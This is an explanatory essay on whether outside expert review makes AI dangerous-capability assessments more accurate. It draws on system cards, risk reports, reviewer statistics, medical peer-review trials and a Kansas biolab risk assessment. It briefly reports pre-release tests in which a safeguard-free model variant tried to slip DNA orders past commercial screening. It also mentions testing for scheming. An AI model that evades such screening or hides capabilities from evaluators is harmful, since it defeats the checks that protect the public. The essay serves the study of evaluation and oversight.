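# Does outside expert review before publication make AI dangerous-capability assessments more accurate?

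## What do outside experts review, and when?

In a dangerous-capability assessment, an AI developer tests one of its models and uses the results to judge whether it could enable severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of this work in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a new model and reports its test results and safeguards. A risk report is a longer argument about how much catastrophic risk a developer's models pose.

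When a company assesses its own model, it chooses the tests and interprets the scores. It has commercial reasons to hope for a finding of low risk, and even a careful team can miss its own mistakes. Developers have therefore begun to bring in outside experts to criticise the draft or test the model themselves. Whether this makes the published conclusions more accurate, meaning closer to the model's real level of capability or risk, depends partly on what the experts see and when they see it.

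### One assessment from start to finish

An assessment starts from a harm, such as a person with a science degree but no experience of dangerous viruses using an AI model to learn how to make one and release it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a similar concern, that models could help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats. OpenAI adds that access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

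Nobody can run that experiment, so testers measure abilities that the harm would require. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biological capabilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra this way in autumn 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results from several kinds of test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about work with viruses, the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. In another test, the model worked as an agent, carrying out many steps with software tools, and tried to get DNA sequences past the screening that commercial DNA makers apply to orders. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand.

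*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of one of OpenAI's own tests, in which the model predicted whether unpublished experiments would support a hypothesis, using 21 results from seven academics. The card also covers an outside group's test, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These tasks fall well short of causing an epidemic, so inferring epidemic risk from the results depends on argument.

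A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, with better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts, or a version of the model that does not refuse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a "railfree" variant without the usual external filters or the model's own safeguards against biological requests, along with suggestions for drawing out its full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. In an October 2024 entry in its public safety policy log, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, but it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026).

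The developer then compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards under its own policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold closest to the virus example is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background.

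No test score determines what "significantly" means. A model that beats virologists on written questions might still fail to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an earlier OpenAI model, found that the railfree variant evaded a commercial DNA screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, but by a known method that an attacker would find inconvenient in practice. Two careful people could disagree about how much that matters. OpenAI has sometimes chosen caution when in doubt. In its 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card, it treated the product as having reached its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which brings extra safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the same threshold.

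Next, under Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists set out the argument in a risk report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Trusted outsiders usually also comment at this stage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether it is adequate for any release or further development that depends on it. They pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

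Any formal external review that Anthropic commissions begins within a week of that hand-over, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the text. Anthropic writes that it will try to hold the full external review before the board's review. Until it does, informal commenters are the outsiders best placed to change a draft, though their remarks need not become public. Formal reviewers can disagree publicly, but the report is largely settled when they do.

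In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described pre-release testing as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests. GPT-6.2 Astra went through that cycle at least once. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion test, whereas previous pre-release versions had refused them all. SecureBio reported the drop, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

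### Three kinds of outside scrutiny

SecureBio did an independent evaluation there, meaning that outsiders ran tests themselves and drew their own conclusions. In an external review, the reviewer instead criticises the assessment that the developer has made. In the virus example, the reviewer would ask whether "this model would not significantly help a beginner" follows from the evidence in the draft. A methodology review is an external review that covers only the tests. The reviewer might ask whether a virology quiz measures anything that a weapon-maker needs, but would not assess the conclusion about risk.

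Companies tend to call all of these "third-party assessment", which makes them easy to confuse, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates independent evaluations from methodology reviews and also describes expert probing. For two launches in 2025, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used the scores as evidence in its own assessment and did not ask the specialists to judge its conclusions.

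The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws its main line elsewhere, according to whose method the outsider uses. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a confirmation assessment examines the developer's work within the developer's own framework. A robustness assessment examines the same safety claim by different methods. (The Forum also has a category for outsiders who add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing, which it calls supplementation.)

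Confirmation takes several forms, and each misses different problems. In replication, outsiders rerun the developer's tests, which can reveal coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change when someone rewords a prompt. Replication is hard to classify because outsiders do the testing but the developer designed the tests. If the virology quiz was the wrong test, rerunning it perfectly will still give the wrong answer.

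In a methodology review, experts can notice that a test rewards general knowledge of microbiology, leaves out planning over many steps, or is too easy or too hard to give useful warning. Because they work from documents, they cannot catch faults that appear only when someone runs the test. The Frontier Model Forum considers these reviews most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. OpenAI chose this kind of review in 2025 for gpt-oss, its openly downloadable models, because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiments.

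Holistic review, as the Forum calls it, covers the whole chain of reasoning from test results to safety conclusion, and is the type closest to external review of a risk report. A good reviewer can notice when a draft treats missing evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or picks out the favourable results. For example, a holistic reviewer should notice if the developer claims that beginners would get stuck in the laboratory but cites no study of beginners in laboratories. Replicating the tests would not reveal that gap. But the reviewer reads a description of the safeguards without seeing them work, and reviewers with different training may reach different verdicts on the same text.

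Robustness assessments can reveal things the developer never thought to look for. They include open-ended testing, in which the outsiders choose the methods, and adversarial testing, in which people try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than the same method applied twice. The results depend on the testers' skill and time, so a failed attack shows only that these testers did not break the safeguards. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute stressed that its hacking tests of OpenAI's models showed the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

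An independent evaluator may also never see the developer's argument. It can establish that a model scores 61% on a virology test without assessing whether the developer drew the right conclusion from that score. So a system card can list several outside evaluations even if no outsider has checked the developer's reasoning.

Besides SecureBio, a few organisations come up again and again:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how far models can work on their own, including on AI research, and it has also reviewed the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports.
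- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that builds and runs its own tests, in biology and chemistry as well as hacking.

Several outside experts often work on the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving early versions of its o3 model to METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

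### Two meanings of "pre-release"

"Pre-release" review can mean review before the developer releases the model or before it publishes the report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings to OpenAI |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
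| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its summary |

SecureBio's work was pre-release in the stronger sense because OpenAI received the findings while it could still change the model, and one version did change. SecureBio published a summary two weeks after the launch.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each new model. Each report covers all the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so outside experts may review a report after the models it covers have been released. For example, a company might release a model in January and send a draft risk report to a reviewer in March, for publication in April. If the reviewer decides that the draft understates how much the model would help a beginner to make a virus, the review may well improve the report, and it may also lead the company to tighten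 the safeguards. But the public has already had the model for two months, and the company released it based on its earlier judgement. Anthropic does publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which narrows this gap, but the formal external review described in its policy applies to the periodic risk reports.

Developers can release a model in stages. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's "pre-release" report includes a safeguards test done after that date. In that test, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

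Even a review before release can be very short. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with an earlier Astra model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days.

### Corrected or only softened

Suppose a draft risk report contains the sentence "This model would significantly help a beginner to make a dangerous virus", and after external review the company changes it to "This model would give a beginner limited help". Perhaps the reviewer noticed that the test gave full marks for answers no beginner could act on. In that case the draft overstated the danger, and the review made the report more accurate. Or perhaps the reviewer had no new evidence, but knew that other companies had published milder conclusions about similar models and thought this one would look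 odd. The review then only brought the report into line with the others and, if the draft was right, created false reassurance, meaning a conclusion that risk is low when it is not.

The published sentence is the same in both cases. A change toward alarm is no easier to interpret, since the reviewer may have found a real danger or may only share the worries of colleagues. An unchanged sentence also reveals little, because the reviewer may have checked it thoroughly or may have had only four days. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs information that the finished report seldom contains, such as the earlier draft, the reviewer's comments, or later evidence of what the model could do.

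## How could one tell whether review made an assessment more accurate?

For catastrophic risks, releasing the model and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe is the most direct check on an assessment, but it hardly works. Suppose developers rate 30 models in a row as low-risk and none of them causes a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a catastrophe rate of about 10% per model. A year without a catastrophe is also poor evidence about any single model, because a model can be able to help a beginner make a virus even if nobody who wants to make one ever asks it. If one dangerous model in a hundred led to a catastrophe within a year (an invented figure), a year without one would lower the chance that a given model was dangerous from 5% to 4.95%.

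Vague thresholds also make it harder to tell whether review made an assessment more accurate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises company safety frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework whose threshold is "material uplift" to a non-expert who wants to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Uplift here means how much better people do with the model than without it. Controlled trials can measure this, but "material" is as open to judgement as "significantly" in Anthropic's policy. Researchers also use "uplift" in different senses, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

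An assessment's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the model tested passed the threshold for expert-level instruction in every weapons domain. In chemistry, however, the researchers detected no uplift on the science, while the model's help in refining the operational side of existing plans came close to the "material" level. If a developer and a reviewer prefer different measures, a review can reverse the conclusion even though neither has learned anything new about the model.

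### Facts, reasoning, conclusion and confidence

An assessment can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. The developer reports facts, such as scores, sample sizes and descriptions of the tests, and reasons from them to a conclusion about whether the model is above or below the threshold. The developer also says how confident it is in that conclusion, in numbers or in words like "very unlikely".

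Review can improve an assessment's reasoning without changing its conclusion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an example from physics, the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had argued that the collider would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Moon and stars are still there. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Nobody can observe a universe in which such a collision has already destroyed their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the earlier limit of two in a billion, so the report's conclusion still held.

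Stated confidence is the easiest of the four to overlook. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, that figure holds only if the argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, there might still be a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A reviewer whose checks halved the chance of a hidden flaw would roughly halve the total risk estimate, but it would still be about 500 times the published one.

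Even ordinary levels of confidence can be hard to justify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. That part concerned whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and it had seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole drops to about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them; a case with several separate routes to the same claim would support higher confidence. A reviewer who persuaded the developer to write "about 70% sure" instead of "95% sure" could have greatly improved the assessment without changing its verdict.

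### What an endorsement is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reader should learn when outside experts endorse a low-risk verdict. In this example, 10% of 1,000 models are above a dangerous-capability threshold. The developers' tests miss 40% of the models above the threshold and wrongly flag 10% of those below it.

Of the 100 dangerous models, the tests flag 60 and miss 40. Of the 900 safe ones, they flag 90 and clear 810. The developers therefore issue 850 "below threshold" verdicts, and 40 of them are wrong. A model that receives this verdict has a 40/850 chance, or about 4.7%, of being above the threshold.

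Now a reviewer examines those 850 verdicts, catches 12 of the 40 wrong ones (30%) and endorses all the others. A second reviewer has the same training as the developer's staff and trusts the same tests, and therefore catches only two of the 40 (5%).

| | Dangerous models rated "below" | All models rated "below" | Chance that a "below" verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 850 | 4.7% |
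| Reviewer who catches 30% of misses | 28 | 838 | 3.3% |
| Reviewer who catches 5% of misses | 38 | 848 | 4.5% |

With either reviewer, the company could write that outside experts had endorsed its assessment. The second reviewer's endorsement is almost no evidence that the assessment is accurate, and even the better reviewer lowers the risk by less than a third. A reader who doesn't know how often the reviewer catches errors can't tell which kind of endorsement it is.

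Reviewers can also persuade developers to withdraw warnings. Suppose the better reviewer caught 12 misses but also persuaded developers to withdraw 12 of their 60 correct warnings. Forty dangerous models would again receive a low-risk verdict, and the chance that such a verdict is wrong would return to 4.7%. If the reviewer instead persuaded developers to withdraw some of the 90 false alarms, the reports would become more accurate and more reassuring.

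### When two experts make the same mistakes

Overlapping blind spots also limit what a second opinion adds to a numerical estimate. Suppose a developer and a reviewer each estimate how likely a beginner is to succeed with the model's help, and the company publishes the average. Both are equally reliable: neither leans high or low overall, and their errors have the same variance, σ². The correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is

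¼(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

The typical error is the square root of this variance. With ρ = 0, the variance halves and the typical error falls 29%, to 0.71σ. With ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.9σ² and the typical error falls only 5%, to 0.95σ.

Adding reviewers of the same kind helps little. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependence between sources can severely reduce the value of each additional source. In their formula, J experts with the same pairwise correlation ρ provide as much information as J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent experts. At a correlation of 0.8, two experts provide as much information as 1.1 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that above 1.25.

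Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of why experts agree, in which overlap between the pieces of evidence plays a central part. They also collected earlier results, including correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate the problem because the formula uses the correlation between experts' errors, and two good experts also agree when both are right.

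In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) took 40 panels whose experts had answered questions with known true values, and looked at where each true value fell within each expert's stated range. The mean correlation between experts was 0.39. If errors on AI risk were correlated to that degree, averaging in a second opinion would cut the typical error by about 17%. I would not rely on the exact figure. A reviewer normally reads the developer's draft first, which probably raises the correlation and reduces the benefit. But a reviewer who finds a scoring bug contributes far more than averaging two opinions can capture.

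### What a reviewer must be told

To catch mistakes in a test, a reviewer must know how the developer ran it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria amount to a list of the information a reviewer needs.

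Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 55% on a quiz about laboratory troubleshooting and concludes that the model is not dangerous. Under STREAM, the developer must explain which threat the quiz relates to, give a sample question, and describe how graders marked the answers. It must also identify the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods. Finally, it must give a margin of error for the score and, where feasible, compare the score with people's, stating who they were and how long they had.

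The most important requirement for the verdict is that the developer must explain which scores would count as evidence for or against the dangerous ability, and whether it chose them in advance. Without this explanation, a reviewer cannot tell what a score of 55% implies. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, science students score 60% on a quiz that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it and calls for more testing. The standard also covers what evidence would have overturned the overall conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results, and any notable disagreements among them. Developers can keep hazardous details out of public reports if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them.

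*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The Gemini report also left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model had beaten human experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the humans had faced a harder format on one test.

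Developers may have improved since then, and reviewers may see details that the public does not. STREAM also rates only the reporting. A company can meet every criterion and still draw the wrong conclusion, so a better STREAM score after review means only that outsiders can check the assessment more easily.

### Five measures of what review achieves

To measure a gain in accuracy, researchers need some standard of what is correct. The available measures get it from different places.

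| Measure | Where the standard comes from | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in drafts | Researchers who inserted the errors | Facts and reasoning |
| Blind grading of drafts before and after review | Graders' judgement | Reasoning, and whether confidence fits the evidence |
| Repeat measurement by others | New tests of the same model | Facts, and some conclusions |
| Forecasts scored later | Later results or events | Stated confidence |
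| Counts of issues resolved | None | Activity only |

The clearest test is to plant errors in an assessment and measure the share that reviewers catch. Researchers have already tested medical journal reviewers this way. The calculation about endorsements depends on this catch rate. But the test only covers errors that somebody already knew how to make. Reviewers who spot a wrong sample size may still miss a threat that nobody in the field has thought of.

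In blind grading, experts compare the two versions of a report without knowing which came first. This works on real drafts and can detect changes in confidence that an error count would miss. However, graders who share the reviewers' outlook will tend to prefer the reviewers' version. Agreement among graders would not show that the version they prefer is more accurate, since Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

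Repeating the measurement is a check that depends less on opinion. For its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier, single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had failed to show a real improvement, so a reviewer who had questioned it would have been right.

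New tests can refute a finding of low ability much more easily than they can confirm it, because they may also fail to elicit the model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

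Forecasts make it possible to test a developer's stated confidence. Once before review and once after, a developer could give a range that it is 90% confident will contain the best score any outside group gets from its model within six months. Cooke's expert panels similarly gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and Cooke checked how often they did. If review makes developers better judges of their own uncertainty, the ranges they give after review should contain the true value closer to 90% of the time. However, such forecasts concern test scores or minor incidents, and skill at predicting these may not carry over to catastrophes.

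Counts of resolved issues are the easiest evidence to collect, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have produced some. But readers cannot tell from these counts whether the developer fixed a real mistake or accepted wording it thought was worse so that it could publish on time. An issue also counts as resolved if the reviewer gives up after an unconvincing reply and the parties mark it as closed. A high count may also just reflect a poor first draft.

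### A trial that could settle it

A randomised trial could combine the better measures. Researchers would collect draft assessments of models whose abilities specialists have since studied at length, remove the names, and keep the later results secret from everyone taking part. They would assign each draft at random to one of three groups. In the first, the developer's own staff spend extra time revising it, because a second look might help even without outsiders. In the second, outside experts review the draft in the usual way. In the third, outside experts see the raw results and write down their own estimate before they read the developer's conclusion. A difference between the last two groups would show how much reading the developer's conclusion first influences reviewers.

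Equal numbers of drafts should understate and overstate the danger. Otherwise a reviewer who always raised the estimate of the danger, or always lowered it, could seem perceptive.

Each developer would state, before and after revision, the probability that the model is above a threshold that the researchers had defined precisely in advance. Researchers would penalize each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, counting "above" as 1 and "below" as 0. Raising the estimate from 5% to 30% cuts the penalty from 0.90 to 0.49 if the model is above the threshold, but increases it from 0.0025 to 0.09 if the model is below. Researchers would count cases of false reassurance separately, and blinded graders would rate the reasoning.

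In each group, the trial would need about 40 drafts that missed a danger to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 30% catch rate. At the invented error rates used earlier, finding 40 natural misses would take 1,000 assessments per group, so researchers would have to plant most of the flaws. They would also need companies to hand over confidential drafts, and the tests used to establish the models' actual abilities might have missed something.

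A single developer could start small by picking half the main claims in a risk report at random, sending only those for outside review, and later having a separate team check all the claims by the same method. One report would provide little evidence, but a company that publishes several a year would soon have enough claims for a useful comparison.

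## What do trials of expert review in other fields show?

Medical journals have been testing their reviewers since the 1990s, and those reviewers do much the same job as someone reviewing a risk report. But journal papers seldom estimate the chance of a disaster. The closest precedents for reviewing such estimates are the outside reviews of two American laboratories for dangerous germs and of a study of nuclear reactor accidents.

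### Errors planted in manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, wrote eight weaknesses into it, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

The researchers also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither measure changed the number of weaknesses that reviewers found. However, reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection, a difference of borderline statistical significance. If the difference is real, the reviewers' verdicts depended partly on something other than the weaknesses they found.

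*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a larger trial at the same journal. Each of 607 reviewers received the same three papers, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) on the first paper, then 2.71 and 3.0 on the later two. Some reviewers attended a training session or worked through a self-taught course after the first paper, but this made only a slight difference.

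Reviewers were best at noticing biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. So reviewers who did not recommend rejection had, on average, noticed fewer of the paper's flaws. Schroter and colleagues warned editors in particular about errors concerning a study's context, which reviewers tended to miss.

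Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper, but the extra reviewers help less than one might expect because some errors are much easier to see than others. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of catching each of the nine major errors, together they would find about 5.7 on average. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that each reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing each of three obvious errors and an 8% chance of noticing each of six subtle ones. One reviewer still finds 2.58 errors on average, but three together find only about 4.2, including nearly all the obvious errors and little more than one of the subtle ones. A fourth reviewer would mostly find the same obvious errors again.

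Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reviewer of a dangerous-capability assessment would make the equivalent mistake by not noticing that the test scores fail to justify the assessment's conclusion.

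Researchers have had little success in making reviewers better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four randomised trials of training, with 616 reviewers, and finds no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate is imprecise. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent slightly under two hours on a paper, with or without training.

A checklist looks more promising, at least for noticing what a paper leaves out. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial each used an online checklist to judge whether one real manuscript properly reported eight important items and whether the trial's main outcome had been switched. They judged 6.39 of these nine points correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process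 and 4.5 expected from random guessing. Two specialists who had read the same manuscripts provided the correct answers. The study therefore measured how well people judge reporting, and a fully reported trial can still have wrong results.

### Papers before and after review

Review makes a paper more accurate only if the author corrects the errors that reviewers find. Goodman and colleagues (1994) compared 111 papers as submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine* with their published versions. Forty-four experts, who did not know the study's purpose, rated 34 aspects of each paper from 1 to 5. Average scores were higher in the published versions on 33 of the 34, and the share of items scoring at least 3 rose from 75% to about 82%. The largest gains were in the discussion of limitations, the extent of generalisation, the use of confidence intervals, and the tone of the conclusions.

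Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because authors who return to a paper after several months often notice its faults themselves. Goodman and colleagues had no comparison group that could separate this effect from the effect of review. A later trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* had such a group. The researchers randomised 129 manuscripts, and two evaluators who did not know which kind of review each had received scored 115 of them before and after review. Papers improved more when a statistician joined the usual reviewers. Suggesting a reporting checklist to the reviewers made little difference, perhaps because nobody required them to answer every question on it.

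*Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* (Jefferson, Rudin and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. It found little empirical evidence that peer review ensures the quality of research, though two studies suggested that it makes papers more readable and better reported. Jefferson and colleagues added that the lack of evidence did not show that peer review fails, because it is so hard to study. Their literature search went only up to June 2004.

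Since then, many biologists and doctors have begun to post their papers online as preprints, usually before peer review. Anyone can compare a preprint with the version a journal later publishes. In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* (2020), Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues did this for 56 papers. Three evaluators checked whether each version reported items such as the statistical tests used and the source of the animals. The average paper reported 67.6% of the applicable items as a preprint and 72.3% after publication, but that share fell for 15 of the 56 papers.

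Part of this small gain came from conflict-of-interest statements. The share of papers with one rose from 46% to 84%, probably because journals require them when authors submit. Without that item, the average improvement fell from 4.7 percentage points to 3.3.

Better reporting may leave a paper's conclusions unchanged. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and published abstracts of 184 papers from the first months of COVID-19. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. The published version contradicted the preprint in only one of the 184 pairs. Over half of the abstracts had smaller changes that strengthened, softened or otherwise adjusted a conclusion.

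*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* shows larger shifts among studies of treatments and other interventions. Of 139 studies with more than one version, 24% changed the conclusion in their abstract. In 21%, the results changed by an amount the researchers considered important, such as a shift of at least a tenth in the estimated effect. But in a third of the pairs of versions whose results changed, the sample size had changed too, so the authors had often added or removed data. Many pairs were also two successive preprints, with no journal involved. *An evaluation of the preprints* reports three reversed conclusions among papers on the 2022 mpox outbreak, though most changes to the numbers left the conclusions intact. It rates the quality of both versions as generally low.

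More recent work has the same limitation. HealthDay (2025) describes a study by Kotanidis and colleagues of 496 randomised trials submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. That journal published 156 of them, and 128 other journals published the rest. The abstracts improved in an average of 0.9 domains of quality between submission and publication, but the study had no comparison group of papers revised without review.

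None of these before-and-after comparisons checked whether the conclusions were true. Brierley and colleagues counted more conservative language as a benefit, and the experts in Goodman's study preferred the more restrained conclusions. Favoring restraint is usually reasonable in medicine, because authors tend to exaggerate how well a treatment works. In an AI assessment, a reviewer who dislikes strong claims might object to a correct warning as readily as to an unfounded reassurance. Reviewers can also do harm by asking for inappropriate revisions, and *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that they sometimes do.

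### The laboratory in Kansas

The US Department of Homeland Security planned to build the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. That disease spreads very easily among cattle and pigs, and Kansas is a hub of the American livestock trade. Congress told the department to assess the risk of building there. It also asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to evaluate the assessment, and blocked construction money until the council had finished. Congress did not ask the council to do its own risk assessment, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010).

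The department had written that the laboratory brought "extremely low risk" compared with the risk that the virus would enter the country some other way. The council's committee replied, in the National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, that the department had never estimated that other risk. The department also had not worked out what its own figures implied over the laboratory's 50-year life, which was a nearly 70% chance that escaped virus would cause an infection outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 2.4% a year, since 1 − 0.976⁵⁰ is about 0.70.

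The reviewers needed no new data to find this. They thought the true risk could be even higher, because the department had left out the daily washing of large-animal pens, which would spray virus into the air. It had also overlooked the veterinary clinics next door, where many sick and susceptible animals are treated. Finally, it had assumed that the authorities could cull 120 to 720 herds a day in an outbreak, which the reviewers did not believe.

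Congress ordered a revised assessment and a second review. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) describes how much the risk estimate had changed.

| | First assessment (2010) | Revised assessment (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | About 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 2.4% | About 0.002% (1 in 46,000) |
| What the figure covers | Escaped virus causes an outbreak | Virus escapes |
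| Routes included | The two riskiest | 142 events |
| Likeliest cause of escape | Contaminated objects, and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The fall is even stranger because the two figures measure different things. The virus has to escape before it can cause an outbreak, and the revised assessment counted far more ways for it to escape. If nothing else had changed, the second figure should have been higher than the first.

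Some of the fall in estimated risk may have been real, because the architects had by then drawn more detailed plans, which the committee considered sound. But the committee also concluded that questionable assumptions had made the estimates "artificially lower". For example, the department assumed, with little justification, that in at least one escape route its workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar facilities. When it had several sources for a number, it sometimes picked the one that gave the lowest risk. The department described its values as conservative, but the committee found many of them optimistic.

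The National Research Council pointed out that small biases of this kind grow quickly when a calculation multiplies them together. If three factors are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, about the size of the whole drop in the annual figure.

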